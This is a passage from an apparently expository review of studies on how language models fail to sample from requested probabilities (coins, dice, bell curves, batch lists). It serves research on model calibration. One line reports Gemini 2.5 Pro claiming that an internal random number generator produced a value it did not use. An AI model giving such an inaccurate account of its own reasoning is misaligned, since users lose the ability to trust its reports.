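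Misunderstanding the request is unlikely to explain the error, because the same Qwen model correctly named the family and its parameters for at least 90 percent of the targets in five of six families of distributions. The figure of 0.678 has no sampling noise, because it is a probability read directly from the model.

### Favourite words and favourite positions

When the requested probability is 50 percent, a consistent lean toward one answer suggests a label preference or an order effect. Swapping the order of the two words in the prompt can distinguish them, since a label preference would still favour the same word after the swap.

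Yang and Zhang did this with 11 pairs of words, such as "sun" and "moon" or "cat" and "dog". They marked one word in each pair and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between the two at even odds. On average, Gemini chose the marked word 75.5 percent of the time when it came first and 62.6 percent when it came second. These figures would add up to 100 percent if only order mattered, and they would be equal if only the label mattered. Both affected Gemini's choices. It chose the marked word 69 percent of the time across the two positions, and 13 points more often when that word came first.

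Preferences differed widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time across both orders, and it also strongly preferred "1" to "0" and "human" to "alien". For "cat" and "dog" it mostly took whichever word came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred "moon" to "sun". Qwen 3 nearly always favoured the first word, and only its preference for "day" over "night" was strong enough to outweigh position. All of the five models tested except Qwen 3 clearly favoured "1" over "0".

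Gemini's preferences vanish at a request of 49 percent, where it never chose the marked word in any of the 11 pairs, even when that word came first. The log-odds formula cannot easily describe this. A 98 percent preference for "sun" at even odds corresponds to a = 3.9, while lowering the request from 50 to 49 percent changes logit(p) by only 0.04. Gemini never chose "sun" in 100 calls at 49 percent, which puts its frequency below 3 percent, and b would have to be above 180 to produce so large a drop. But at a request of 45 percent Gemini gave 2 percent ones, which implies a b of only about 19, or 39 if it preferred "1" as strongly as "sun".

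A simpler explanation fits better, namely that Gemini uses its favourite word or position only to break a tie. If so, the preference would not affect a 30 percent coin. But in a model that responds weakly to the requested probability, the preference affects every request.

People also favour heads. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) cites a 2014 report by Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti that more than 80 percent of people who imagine a series of coin flips start with heads. The order of the words affects people too. When the question mentioned heads first, 87 percent started with heads, compared with 67 percent when it mentioned tails first.

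Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, to "flip a fair coin", with at least 100 repetitions per model. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 always answered heads. GPT-3.5 answered heads 90 percent of the time, GPT-4 89 percent, and a small Qwen model 81 percent, which is close to the human figure. At a temperature of 1.5, every model still answered heads at least 74 percent of the time.

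Word order affected the models differently from people. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for 20 flips at a temperature of 1.5, four of the six models started with heads more often if the prompt mentioned tails first. The Qwen model's rate of starting with heads rose from 47 to 91 percent. Many replies at this temperature were unusable, including 80 percent of those from Llama 3.1, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The results still show that reversing the options can move a model in either direction. A tester who uses only one order could mistake an effect of word order for a preference for heads.

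### Sorting the errors

The table gives rough values of a and b for the cases above, as illustrative calculations from published figures.

| Case | b: response to the number | a: pull toward one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base models told how often a coin lands heads (Gupta and colleagues) | near 0 | 0.4 to 1.4, toward heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompt mentions only "1" (Xiao and colleagues) | unknown | 1.6 toward "1", if b = 1 |
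| Nemotron without reasoning, requests of one third to two thirds (Foster) | 0.9 | 1.5, toward the named letter |
| Qwen3.8 without reasoning, requests of one third to two thirds (Foster) | 2.1 | 0.6, toward the named letter |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, word pairs (Yang and Zhang) | effectively a step | acts only at 50 percent |

The base models' errors lean toward a fixed frequency of 60 to 80 percent rather than 50 percent. A pull toward 50 percent requires b to be small and a to be close to zero, and no model in the table clearly meets both conditions.

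With a = 1.6 and b = 1, Llama would answer "1" in about 68 percent of calls when asked for 30 percent, although that share would rise steadily with the requested percentage.

Foster's results for two models show that one curve can contain opposite errors. Qwen3.8 overreacts to changes in the request between one third and two thirds, where its b is about 2. It underreacts between 1 and 25 percent, where the frequency of the named letter rises only from 18 to 21 percent, a b of about 0.05. Nemotron's b also falls, from 0.9 in the middle to about 0.16 at the low end, and both models produce low-probability outcomes too often.

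### Why do some studies find steps and others gradual curves?

The models' age may explain part of the difference. The four models that Xiao and colleagues tested came out between mid-2024 and spring 2025, and most of those that Gupta and colleagues tested are from 2024 or earlier, while the clearest steps come from models released later. But age cannot explain all of it, because Qwen3.8 and Nemotron, which Foster tested, are newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither had a step when it answered without reasoning.

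Zhao and colleagues tested the older models only at 70 percent, and that single request can't distinguish a step from a strong preference for "1". Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 70B, probably answered "1" every time, but a model with a = 1.6 and b = 1 would come close, answering "1" about 92 percent of the time.

Reasoning is better supported as a cause of steps, because Foster switched it on and off in the same models with the same prompts. Qwen3.8 and Nemotron went from irregular curves to steps when they reasoned. But Gemma 4 had a step without reasoning, so reasoning isn't necessary. Some kinds of written reasoning also don't produce a step. Xiao and colleagues' models wrote an explanation before each answer, and Llama still answered 1 far too often when the requested probability was low.

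How a model reasons may matter more than whether it reasons. When asked to answer "1" 75 percent of the time, Llama proposed in one published explanation to imagine three coin flips and answer "0" only if all three came up heads. It then wrote "tails, heads, tails" and answered "1". The scheme was wrong, because three fair flips would give "1" 87.5 percent of the time, but a different set of invented flips could have led to a different answer. In another reply, Llama decided to choose a number from the larger of two intervals, which always leads to the more probable answer. If newer models mostly reason in this second way, they would produce steps. These examples are too few to show how often either kind of reasoning occurs.

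The number of probabilities in the prompt doesn't determine the shape of the curve. Yang and Zhang's prompt gave both probabilities and produced steps, but Foster's gave only one and also produced steps once the models reasoned. Giving both probabilities in Xiao and colleagues' prompt brought Llama closer to the diagonal. Other parts of the wording might determine the shape, such as the statement that the model has no random number generator, which could encourage it to invent coin flips.

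Averaging over prompts, as Foster did with his 12 versions, can also make sharp behaviour look gradual. Gupta and colleagues averaged over 50 sentences, so their plots could hide differences between prompts in the same way. Xiao and colleagues drew a separate curve for each wording, so averaging over prompts can't explain their results.

Reasoning has the strongest evidence of these explanations because it is the only one that a study varied while keeping the model and the prompt fixed. None of the studies described so far tested Xiao and colleagues' four wordings on a model known to have a step, or Yang and Zhang's prompt on Llama 3.1 70B. Foster's comparison of reasoning on and off used only prompts that named one probability. One experiment could cover most of these gaps by testing an older and a newer model, each with and without reasoning, and with one or both probabilities in the prompt.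 These eight conditions would take 80,800 calls, at 100 calls for each of 101 requests.

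## Do models do better with dice, bell curves and other named distributions?

Models do no better when a request allows more than two answers. They still give a few answers far too often, but it is harder to predict which ones. Yang and Zhang's three-option test, described earlier, shows this difficulty. The requested probability of "1" stayed at 40 percent while "2" gained probability at the expense of "0".

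Four of the five models, all but Kimi K2, switched to "2" in a nearly clean step. The switch from "0" to "1" was less sharp. When "0" was the most probable answer by only one percentage point, at 41 percent, most models fell well short of giving it every time. The models therefore departed from the rule of giving the most probable answer mainly when that answer was "0".

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports results from 200 independent calls to GPT-4o for each request. When asked to choose among three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, GPT-4o chose the first 98 percent of the time. With five answers at 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, it chose the first every time. The most probable answer was also listed first in both requests, so a preference for the first option would produce the same result. Another request assigned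 50 percent each to "1" and "5" and zero to the three digits between them. GPT-4o always answered "1", so it avoided the digits with zero probability but ignored the even split.

The same experiments covered three smaller instruction-trained models, and their TVs show that models can fail the same request in different ways. The request was for "1" and "5" 40 percent of the time each, "2" and "4" 10 percent each, and "3" never. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.60, exactly what a model would get by always answering "1" or always "5". On the four other requests, its score also matched that of a model that always gives a single most probable answer. Mistral 7B scored 0.73, which is possible only if "1" and "5" together made up at most about 27 percent of its replies, rather than the requested 80 percent. Mistral therefore mostly gave answers that should have been rare or absent.

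### Favourite numbers

When all answers are equally likely, as with a fair die, there is no most probable answer to choose. None of these studies tested a six-sided die, but several asked for one of a set of equally likely numbers. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o answered "7" in 97 percent of 200 calls. That gives a TV of at least 0.87, compared with about 0.08 for a perfect sampler over 200 calls. From 1 to 100, it answered "42" in 78 percent of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered "37" 52 percent of the time. Models from five other families also favoured particular numbers: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

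Gu and colleagues found the same habit in models that reason before they answer. They sent each request 1,024 times, in independent calls, to models from the Gemini and Qwen3 families. The requests were for a digit from 0 to 9, a decimal between two limits, or a value from a normal distribution (the bell curve). For whole numbers, models often favoured 7 and 42, and some favoured the middle of the range. The team suspects that models favour 7 and 42 because these numbers appear often in training text. Switching reasoning off did not help, and Qwen3 8B then answered "42" every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100.

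The paper gives p-values for four of these models on three tests: the ten digits, the interval from 0 to 1 and the normal distribution. The largest of the 12 is about 2 × 10^-42, so chance cannot explain any of the errors. Changing the temperature didn't remove the errors. Higher temperatures brought some frequencies closer to the target, but the highest p-value for the normal distribution was still only 7 × 10^-8, at a temperature of 1.8. Above 2, many replies became unusable and some contained absurdly large numbers.

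The published reasoning gives some idea of why thinking longer adds so little randomness. To choose a random letter, Qwen3 14B squared 1234, took four digits from the middle and converted them to a position in the alphabet, which gave "m". Every step after choosing 1234 is fixed, so the letter is only as random as that starting number, which is an obvious choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an internal random number generator had produced a 3, and then answered 8.

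### Favourite positions

Models sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the list. When Gu and colleagues asked for one of "left, right, up, down, fire" with equal probability, models favoured "up", which was third. When the team changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favoured "left" and "right", which were third and fourth. They seem to favour the middle of the list, or just past it.

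The server patrol described earlier shows how such a preference can help an attacker. The prompt asked for each of the four servers, A to D, with equal probability, which would limit an attacker to a 75 percent success rate. No attacker took part. The team used the frequencies observed in 1,024 calls to calculate how often the best attack, which targets the least inspected server, would succeed. That rate is 100 percent minus the server's share of inspections. The attack would succeed 96.6 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent of the time against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

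Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70.0 percent of calls, B in 29.7 percent, A in 0.2 percent and D in 0.1 percent. Its TV from the uniform distribution is about 0.50, well below the 0.75 of a model that always inspects the same server, yet an attacker would do almost equally well against either. TV adds up the errors on all four servers, but an attacker needs only one that is rarely inspected. The weakness would also be easy to notice, because ten inspections in a row would all fall on B or C about 97 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for a uniform patrol.

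Zhao and colleagues found a similar bias toward the middle in multiple-choice questions. Six models each wrote 1,000 medical questions in separate calls, with an instruction to distribute the correct answer evenly among positions A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8 percent of questions and at D in 5.5 percent. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6 percent and at A in 4.5 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the mildest bias, with 36.8 percent at C. All six models put between 65 and 82 percent of the correct answers at B or C, compared with 50 percent in an even distribution.

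These errors are smaller than those for favourite numbers, with TVs from 0.15 to 0.32. The instruction was also less direct than a stated probability, because "evenly distributed" describes a set of questions and each call wrote only one. Gu and colleagues also found that Gemini models favoured C, but their prompt did not mention the answer's position, so that result shows a default bias rather than a failure to follow an instruction.

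### Bell curves and other named distributions

Zhao and colleagues tested the same 11 models on 15 distributions, including the 70 percent coin, with 1,000 independent calls each. Only Llama 4 Scout passed the coin test, and all 11 models failed on every one of the other 14 distributions, which have more than two outcomes.

With 1,000 draws, a model fails the test for continuous distributions if the share of its answers below some value is off by more than about 7 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance measures the size of the errors in the same units as the answers, so a distance of 0.5 is small for heights in centimetres but very large for numbers between 0 and 1.

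The table therefore compares the published distances with two calculated distances. The first is the average distance a perfect sampler would show by chance from a reference sample of 1,000 values. The second is the distance for a model that always gives the same central answer.

| Target | Perfect sampler | Always the same answer | Best model | Median model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
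| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 (always 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.06 | 0.80 (always 0) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Heads in 10 fair coin flips (binomial) | 0.09 | 1.23 (always 5) | 0.80 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Count of random events, mean 5 (Poisson) | 0.13 | 1.75 (always 5) | 0.52 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

For all four targets, the median model is closer to a model that always gives the same answer than to a perfect sampler. These errors are large, not small deviations that were detectable only because the test used 1,000 draws.

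Different kinds of error can produce the same distance. For the normal distribution, a distance of 0.55 could come from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.31, or from one of the right width centred on 0.55. Other results suggest that the answers are too tightly bunched. In the 200-call experiments described above, GPT-4o's decimals between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for uniform draws. A bell curve with that centre and standard deviation would be about 0.17 from the uniform target, close to the 0.16 that Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

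Qwen3 32B had the worst scores for the uniform and binomial targets, and they suggest a different kind of failure. The number of heads in ten flips lies between 0 and 10, so its binomial distance of 5.0 is possible only if every answer was 0 or every answer was 10. Its distance for a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1, was 1.5, although valid answers can't be more than 0.5 away. An answer of 2 every time would give exactly 1.5. Both 10 and 2 were parameters in the prompts, so the recorded answers were probably numbers from the prompts. We can't tell from the distances whether the model copied them or the study's software picked the wrong number out of its replies.

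Zhao and colleagues conclude that sampling gets worse as distributions become more complex, but the evidence for this is weak for independent calls. Almost every pass rate is zero, so only the distances between the samples and the target can be compared, and these grow with the target's spread even if the model is no worse at the task. Dividing each distance by the target's standard deviation removes this effect. The median distance is then 0.59 for the uniform distribution, 0.55 for the normal and 0.57 for a chi-square distribution, which the study places in its hardest group.

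Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 cut GPT-4o's distance for the normal distribution from 0.60 to 0.25. But even at 1.2, GPT-4o passed only one of the 15 tests, and Gemma 3 passed none.

A model can identify a distribution correctly and still sample from it poorly. Arabi and colleagues measured a median excess total variation distance between 0.37 and 0.82 on five families of distributions, even though their small Qwen model could output the families' names and parameters almost without error.

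### Population shares and heights

Requests for realistic variety combine several distributions in one prompt. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write instructions for an image generator, each describing one person in a coat. They specified US census shares for gender and ethnicity, a normal distribution for height with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and equal shares for seven coat colours. They also told the models to draw each attribute independently. Each model wrote 1,000 descriptions, each in a separate call.

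| Model | Men, percent | Hispanic, percent | Asian, percent | Standard deviation of height, cm | Most common coat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 14.3 percent each |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 3.0 | green, 54 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.4 | 6.0 | 28.5 | 5.6 | green, 28 percent |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.3 | 27.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | red, 39 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.7 | 6.5 | 17.0 | 0.9 | green, 96 percent |
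| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.7 | 1.5 | green, 55 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3 | 10.3 | 29.1 | 3.9 | red, 54 percent |

Average heights were only 2 to 4 cm above the target, but the heights varied far too little in every model. About a third of the people should have been shorter than 159 cm or taller than 179 cm. Llama 3.3's heights averaged 172.5 cm with a standard deviation of 0.9 cm, so nearly everyone it described was within 2 or 3 cm of that average.

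The models erred in different directions on the population shares. GPT-4o described three men for every woman, while Llama 4 Scout described almost no men. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, and Llama 4 Scout did so more than twice as often as requested. Part of this may come from the prompt's single example, a 165 cm Hispanic woman in a blue coat, which could have made those attributes more common in some models' output and less common in others'. Qwen3's ethnic shares had a TV of only 0.07, and its largest error was 7 points too many Hispanic people, but it still failed the statistical test.

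Five of the models together failed 19 of 20 tests even when the team asked for one attribute at a time, so the prompt's complexity does not explain the errors. The only pass was DeepSeek-V3.2 on gender, with 51.9 percent men. Heights were still bunched, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 6.7 cm, and Llama 3.3 chose green for 98.4 percent of coats.

### Which coin patterns carry over?

Models concentrate on a few answers for every kind of target tested here, as they do with the coin. The order of the options also affects their choices, but differently in longer lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 leaned toward the first word when choosing between two, whereas in the action lists, the servers and the multiple-choice questions, models mostly favored options near the middle.

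The tendency to give the more probable answer carries over less well. In the single-attribute test of gender, Zhao and colleagues asked for 50.5 percent women and 49.5 percent men, and four of the five models described women at least 96.9 percent of the time. Either a step response or a preference for describing women could produce these numbers, and the researchers did not swap the two percentages to find out which did.

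Ethnicity is a better test because one group was clearly the largest, with non-Hispanic White people making up 57.5 percent of the population. When asked for ethnicity alone, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout gave that answer too often, more than 93 percent of the time, as did GPT-OSS-120B at 71 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 gave it too rarely, at 43 and 45 percent.

The results for the normal distribution are also evidence against a general rule. The most probable value is the mean, so a model that followed the rule would always answer 0 and score a distance of 0.80. Nine of the 11 models scored between 0.27 and 0.72, so they varied their answers, but not enough or not in the right places. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 14B's answers clustered about half a standard deviation above and below the mean and were less common at the mean itself.

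## Does asking for many draws in one response help?

Asking for many draws in one response usually brings the share of each answer much closer to the requested probability, because the model can adjust later draws based on earlier ones. The individual draws are still far from random.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a test in which GPT-4o had to choose between two answers with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, in lists of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 draws, with 40 lists of each length. With one draw per list, the share of each answer was off by 30 points, as it would be for a model that always gives the likelier answer. The error fell to 6 points with two draws per list and stayed between 5 and 9 points for the longer lists. Making more independent calls would not have reduced the 30-point error.

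### A correct total without any randomness

A model can produce the requested share of ones by following a fixed rule, such as always writing the digit that keeps the share so far closest to the request. Asked for ten draws with a 30 percent probability of "1", a model using this rule would write "0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0". Exactly 30 percent of those values are ones, but the model would write the same list every time. A user who read only the second value would always get "1", instead of getting it 30 percent of the time.

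Yang and Zhang found much the same pattern when they asked for two, three or ten draws per response, with 100 calls for each requested probability. The first draw still followed a step, with a step-similarity of 0.958 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two draws. The second draw followed a zigzag. It was almost always "1" when the request was 49 percent, but almost always "0" when it was just above 50 percent. The rule predicts this because at 49 percent the first draw is "0", so a "1" brings the share of 1s to one half, and at 51 percent the first draw is "1", so a "0" does the same. Under the rule, the curve for the third draw should fall twice as the requested probability rises, and Gemini's did. Four other models also zigzagged on the second draw.

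The rule also predicts the step-similarity of the average over all positions in the list. With D draws, the share of ones must be a multiple of 1/D, so the average miss over all requests is 1/(4D) and the step-similarity is 1/D. The table compares this prediction with Gemini's results and the score a perfect sampler would get by chance.

| Draws per response | Fixed rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Perfect sampler |
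|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.501 | about 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.246 | about 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.138 | about 0.04 |

Gemini's average curve approaches the diagonal about as fast as that of a model with no randomness would, but with three draws Gemini did better than such a model could, so its totals must have varied between calls for some requests. GPT-4o's totals varied too. In lists of two draws at 70 and 30 percent, the closest a model with no randomness could get is one of each answer, which misses by 20 points. GPT-4o missed by only 6 points, so it must have written the rarer answer in some lists and not in others.

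Yang and Zhang considered asking for a long list and keeping only the last value. This works poorly, because Gemini's ninth and tenth draws were still much further from the diagonal than its average. Under the fixed rule, a longer list would not help, since each position always holds the same value, "0" or "1", for a given request.

### Too little variation between lists

If each draw independently has a 15 percent chance of being a "1", a list of ten draws contains no "1"s 19.7 percent of the time, exactly one 34.7 percent of the time, two 27.6 percent, and three or more 18.0 percent. Yang and Zhang had five models each write 1,000 lists of ten draws at this requested probability. For every model, the number of "1"s varied less between lists than it would with independent draws, and most models wrote exactly one "1" in a large majority of lists.

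If a model asked for lists of ten draws, each with a 15 percent chance of being "1", always wrote exactly one "1" per list, only 10 percent of its draws would be ones. It could reach 15 percent by writing one "1" in half of its lists and two in the other half. The overall frequency would then be correct, but the number of ones per list would have a variance of 0.25 instead of the 1.275 expected from independent draws. This would matter to someone simulating groups of ten patients who each have a 15 percent risk of a side effect. More than a third of real groups would have either no cases or at least three, but none of the simulated groups would.

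Qwen 3 failed differently, writing no ones in 98.8 percent of its lists and a single "1" in the rest, so only about 0.1 percent of its draws were ones. At this requested probability, later draws hardly made up for the missing ones, and the step lasted through all ten draws.

Yang and Zhang also doubt that picking one value at random from each list would help. They are right about Qwen 3, whose lists have the wrong share of ones. But if every list contained exactly three ones in ten, a fair random pick from each would give "1" 30 percent of the time, and picks from separate lists would be independent. The lack of variation in the number of ones matters only when someone uses several values from the same list. The main drawback is that the pick needs a random number generator outside the model, and that generator could have flipped the 30 percent coin directly.

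The order of the values can repeat from one list to the next as much as the totals do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared ten lists of 20 values from GPT-4o for each of five targets. The order was nearly the same in every list, with rank correlations between lists ranging from 0.966 to 1.000. Independent lists would have correlations near zero.

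Examining a single list does not always reveal the problem. For the fair coin, the correlation between neighbouring values was −0.49, because GPT-4o tended to alternate. For a target with five unequal probabilities, it was +0.55, because GPT-4o grouped equal values together. But for the 70 percent coin it was −0.04, about what independent draws would give in a list of 20. Each of the 70 percent coin's lists would have looked random by this measure, and the repetition was visible only when the lists were compared with each other.

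*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model's written reasoning included a plan to make a list of 84 items by repeating each outcome according to its target count and then shuffling the list. However, the model had no code tool or other source of randomness for the shuffle. The study concludes that the model prioritized matching the frequencies over making the draws independent.

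### A thousand values in one response

Zhao and colleagues tested much longer lists, asking their 11 models for 1,000 values from each of the 15 distributions in one response. The models passed 18 of the 165 tests, compared with one when each value came from a separate call. The median model passed one of its 15 tests, and the best, GPT-4o, passed six.

Pass rates understate the improvement on the 70 percent coin. The median miss fell from 31 percentage points in independent calls to 6 in batches. In batches, GPT-4o came closest and missed by almost nothing, while Llama 3.3 70B was furthest off and missed by 16 points. Only Llama 4 Scout did worse in a batch, missing by 13 points instead of 2.

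For other targets the gains were smaller. The median Wasserstein distance for the number of heads in ten fair flips fell from 1.2 to 0.56, where a perfect sampler would score about 0.09. For the Poisson distribution it fell from 1.0 to 0.62, where a perfect sampler would score about 0.13. For the gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive numbers, it fell only from 1.7 to 1.5. A model can easily keep a running total when there are two possible answers, but with a continuous distribution it would have to track how many values have fallen into every part of the range.

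Passing a test also means less for a batch than for independent calls, because the tests assume independent draws and ignore their order. A list of 700 ones followed by 300 zeros would pass the coin test perfectly. Zhao and colleagues found a milder example in a supplementary test, where they asked three models for pairs of correlated numbers, X and Y, each from a bell curve. In batches, all three models passed the test on all the Y values but failed the test on the Y values from pairs in which X was above zero.

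The results also differ greatly between temperature settings, though perhaps by chance. GPT-4o missed the coin's requested probability by 28 points at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5, almost nothing at 1.0, and 11 points at 1.2. Each figure comes from a single list of 1,000 values that depend on one another, so it counts as only one observation of how the model writes lists. Several lists at each temperature would be needed to tell an effect of temperature from variation between lists.

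### Does the error grow with more draws?

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of draws from 50 to 2,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, using the 70 percent coin and the normal distribution. In batches, the error fell at first and then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 values. They attribute the fall to the model having more chances to correct itself in longer lists, and the rise to errors building up as the text grows.

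Their formula for these effects defines correction as how far the error has fallen from its starting value to its lowest point so far, and drift as how far it has risen since that point. Starting error minus correction plus drift therefore always equals the current error, whatever caused the errors, so the formula doesn't test the explanation. Drift is still plausible because models lose count in long lists. Gu and colleagues found that models often failed to write the requested 1,024 values.

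Zhao and colleagues also claim that the error drifts upward as more independent calls are made. This can't be a general effect of making more calls if the prompt, settings and model stay the same. The frequencies from 2,000 calls are the average of the frequencies from two sets of 1,000. The combined error is therefore at most the average of the two sets' errors, and it is smaller when those errors are in opposite directions. So the expected error cannot rise as calls are added. Their formula for independent calls, described earlier, implies the same.

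An upward drift in one experiment could still be due to chance, especially if each larger sample contains the smaller ones, because neighbouring points on the plot then move together. The provider might also have changed the model while the calls were running.

The evidence of an error grows with the number of calls, because the p-value shrinks even when the error stays the same size. Zhao and colleagues partly describe their result this way, and this weaker claim is correct.

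### One draw at a time, with earlier draws in view

Gu and colleagues separated the effect of seeing earlier draws from the effect of writing one long response by making a new call for each draw, with either all earlier draws or only the last one in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro sampled the digits 0 to 9 fairly evenly when the prompt included all earlier draws, but with a strong bias when it included only the last one. This supports the idea that the model counts earlier draws, which it can't do from the last one alone. Even with all earlier draws in the prompt, the model did not produce a good normal distribution.

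The two versions also differed in how successive draws were related. When Gemini could see all its earlier draws, it tended to move away from recent values, so values up to about ten draws apart had a small negative correlation. Some negative correlation is inevitable when a model evens out its totals. For example, any two cards dealt from a shuffled pack of ten different digits have a correlation of −0.11, because a digit that has been dealt cannot come up again.

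When Gemini was shown only its previous draw, it moved back and forth between the low digits 1 and 2 and the digit 7. The correlation was strong, negative between consecutive draws, positive between draws two apart, and so on. This method is also slow, because each call has to wait for the previous one.

In some of Gu and colleagues' batches, the values repeated every ten draws. A repeating pattern would make the server patrol described earlier predictable. If the patrol cycled through A, B, C and D, it would inspect each server exactly a quarter of the time, but an attacker who had worked out the cycle could succeed every time instead of 75 percent of the time.

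When the team repeated the same batch request, the first and second values across the lists still did not follow the target distribution, and lists for the normal distribution always began within a very narrow range. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) reports the same trade-off in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where independent draws had large errors and draws within a batch were highly correlated.

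### Earlier studies of lists

In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) had an older model, GPT-3.5, write 100 values either in one response or one at a time within the same conversation. Writing them in one response gave similar or better results for four of five distributions. It did worse for the binomial, with an average p-value of about 10^-13, compared with 0.26 for values written one at a time.

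They then tested five models on word problems, such as predicting births per hour from a past average, with each list of values generated in a single response. For 14 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution, no list passed. The highest pass rate was 50 percent, for Vicuna on the normal distribution. These tests were lenient by later standards, because 100 values reveal only large errors.

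Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for 20 fair coin flips in one response and studied the order of the flips. In overlapping stretches of eight flips, most models changed sides about 5 times out of a possible 7, or about 71 percent, even at higher temperatures. A fair coin averages 3.5 changes, or 50 percent, and people who make up sequences change sides about 60 percent of the time. Most models also produced too many stretches with close to four heads and too few long runs of the same side.

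The fixed rule described above would produce strict alternation at a request of 50 percent, and GPT-4 often wrote that at a temperature of 0. But keeping a running total cannot fully explain the results. Llama 3 switched between heads and tails 65 percent of the time when it separated the letters with spaces, but only 38 percent without spaces. It also began 97.4 percent of its lists with heads, tails, heads, heads, while Llama 3.1 did not favor that opening.

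Van Koevering and Kleinberg tried eight descriptions of the same task, and models alternated too often with all of them. The effect was strongest when the task was to assign 20 patients at random to a treatment or a control group. Llama 3.1 switched groups 80 percent of the time. Trials randomize so that nobody can predict the next assignment, but a doctor who always guessed a switch would have been right four times in five.

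## Where does the error arise?

When asked for a list of answers, a model can come close to the requested share of the less probable answer, even if it almost never gives that answer in separate calls. The number in the prompt therefore clearly has some effect on the output, and the error arises somewhere between reading that number and printing a single answer. The model may misunderstand the target, or the decoder may sample badly from good probabilities. The error may also come from the temperature, the reasoning before the answer, or the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers have tested all five explanations, though mostly on different models.

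### Does the model understand the target?

The recognition test by Xiao and colleagues, described earlier, separates judging draws from producing them. Llama 3.1 70B could usually tell which coin had produced a set of computer-generated draws, but it often failed to identify the requested coin from draws it had generated itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute its few errors on the computer-generated sets to chance variation, such as a fair coin that gave 48 ones.

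Llama can therefore recognize the output of a 30 percent coin, which rules out a plain misunderstanding of the request, at least for this model. But the test only required estimating the share of ones in a list and comparing it with a number, which is a different skill from giving "1" a probability of 0.3.

The evidence from smaller models is weaker than it first appears. Arabi and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which named the distribution's family and parameters correctly for most targets. But the prompt had stated both, so the model may only have copied them. When asked to list outcomes with their probabilities, the same model produced lists with a median TV of 0.71 from the target. A model this small may not have a usable version of the target.

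*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a test in which GPT-4o wrote down the probabilities for five targets and a program then made 200 draws from each written distribution. The draws were within 0.05 of the target every time, which is no further off than expected by chance. GPT-4o could have copied these probabilities from the prompt, but a second test shows that they affect its choice. It answered A in all 200 calls when the prompt gave A 70 percent and B 30 percent, and B in all 200 when the percentages were swapped.

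The same paper also tests GPT-4o in a case where copying is impossible. For 100 questions from US opinion surveys, the model either estimated how the public had answered or answered as 100 different people, one per call. The average TV from the real survey results was 0.22 for the estimates and 0.46 for the pooled answers. The two errors were almost uncorrelated across questions, with a coefficient of 0.008. If ignorance caused the error in the pooled answers, that error should have been largest on the questions where the estimates were worst. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o estimated worst, the pooled answers were further off, at 0.49 against 0.34.

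This shows that a model can estimate a distribution reasonably well even when its separate answers fail to reproduce it. It is only indirect evidence about coins, because nobody asked the simulated people to answer at random.

### The probabilities are wrong before the draw

For short answers, researchers can check whether the error comes from the model's probabilities by adding up the token probabilities that lead to each answer, without drawing any samples.

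Arabi and colleagues compared a model's exact probabilities with 27 target distributions, each with at most 12 possible outcomes. The median total variation distance (TV) was 0.37, so for a typical target, more than a third of the probability was on the wrong outcomes before any token was sampled. More calls to the model cannot reduce this figure because it contains no chance variation. However, the result comes from one small model.

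GPT-4o's error arose in the probabilities it assigned to its answers, and the decoder sampled from those probabilities correctly. When GPT-4o was asked for answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the token scores of its two highest-scoring answers differed by 3.75. That difference should make the second answer appear about 2 percent of the time, and it did appear in about 2 percent of calls.

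With no probabilities in the prompt, GPT-4o's score for A was 6.5 above its score for B. Adding a request for 70 percent A and 30 percent B should have cut this gap to 0.85, but it raised the gap to 14.75, making B even less likely. In this case, the request affected the model much as an instruction to choose A would have.

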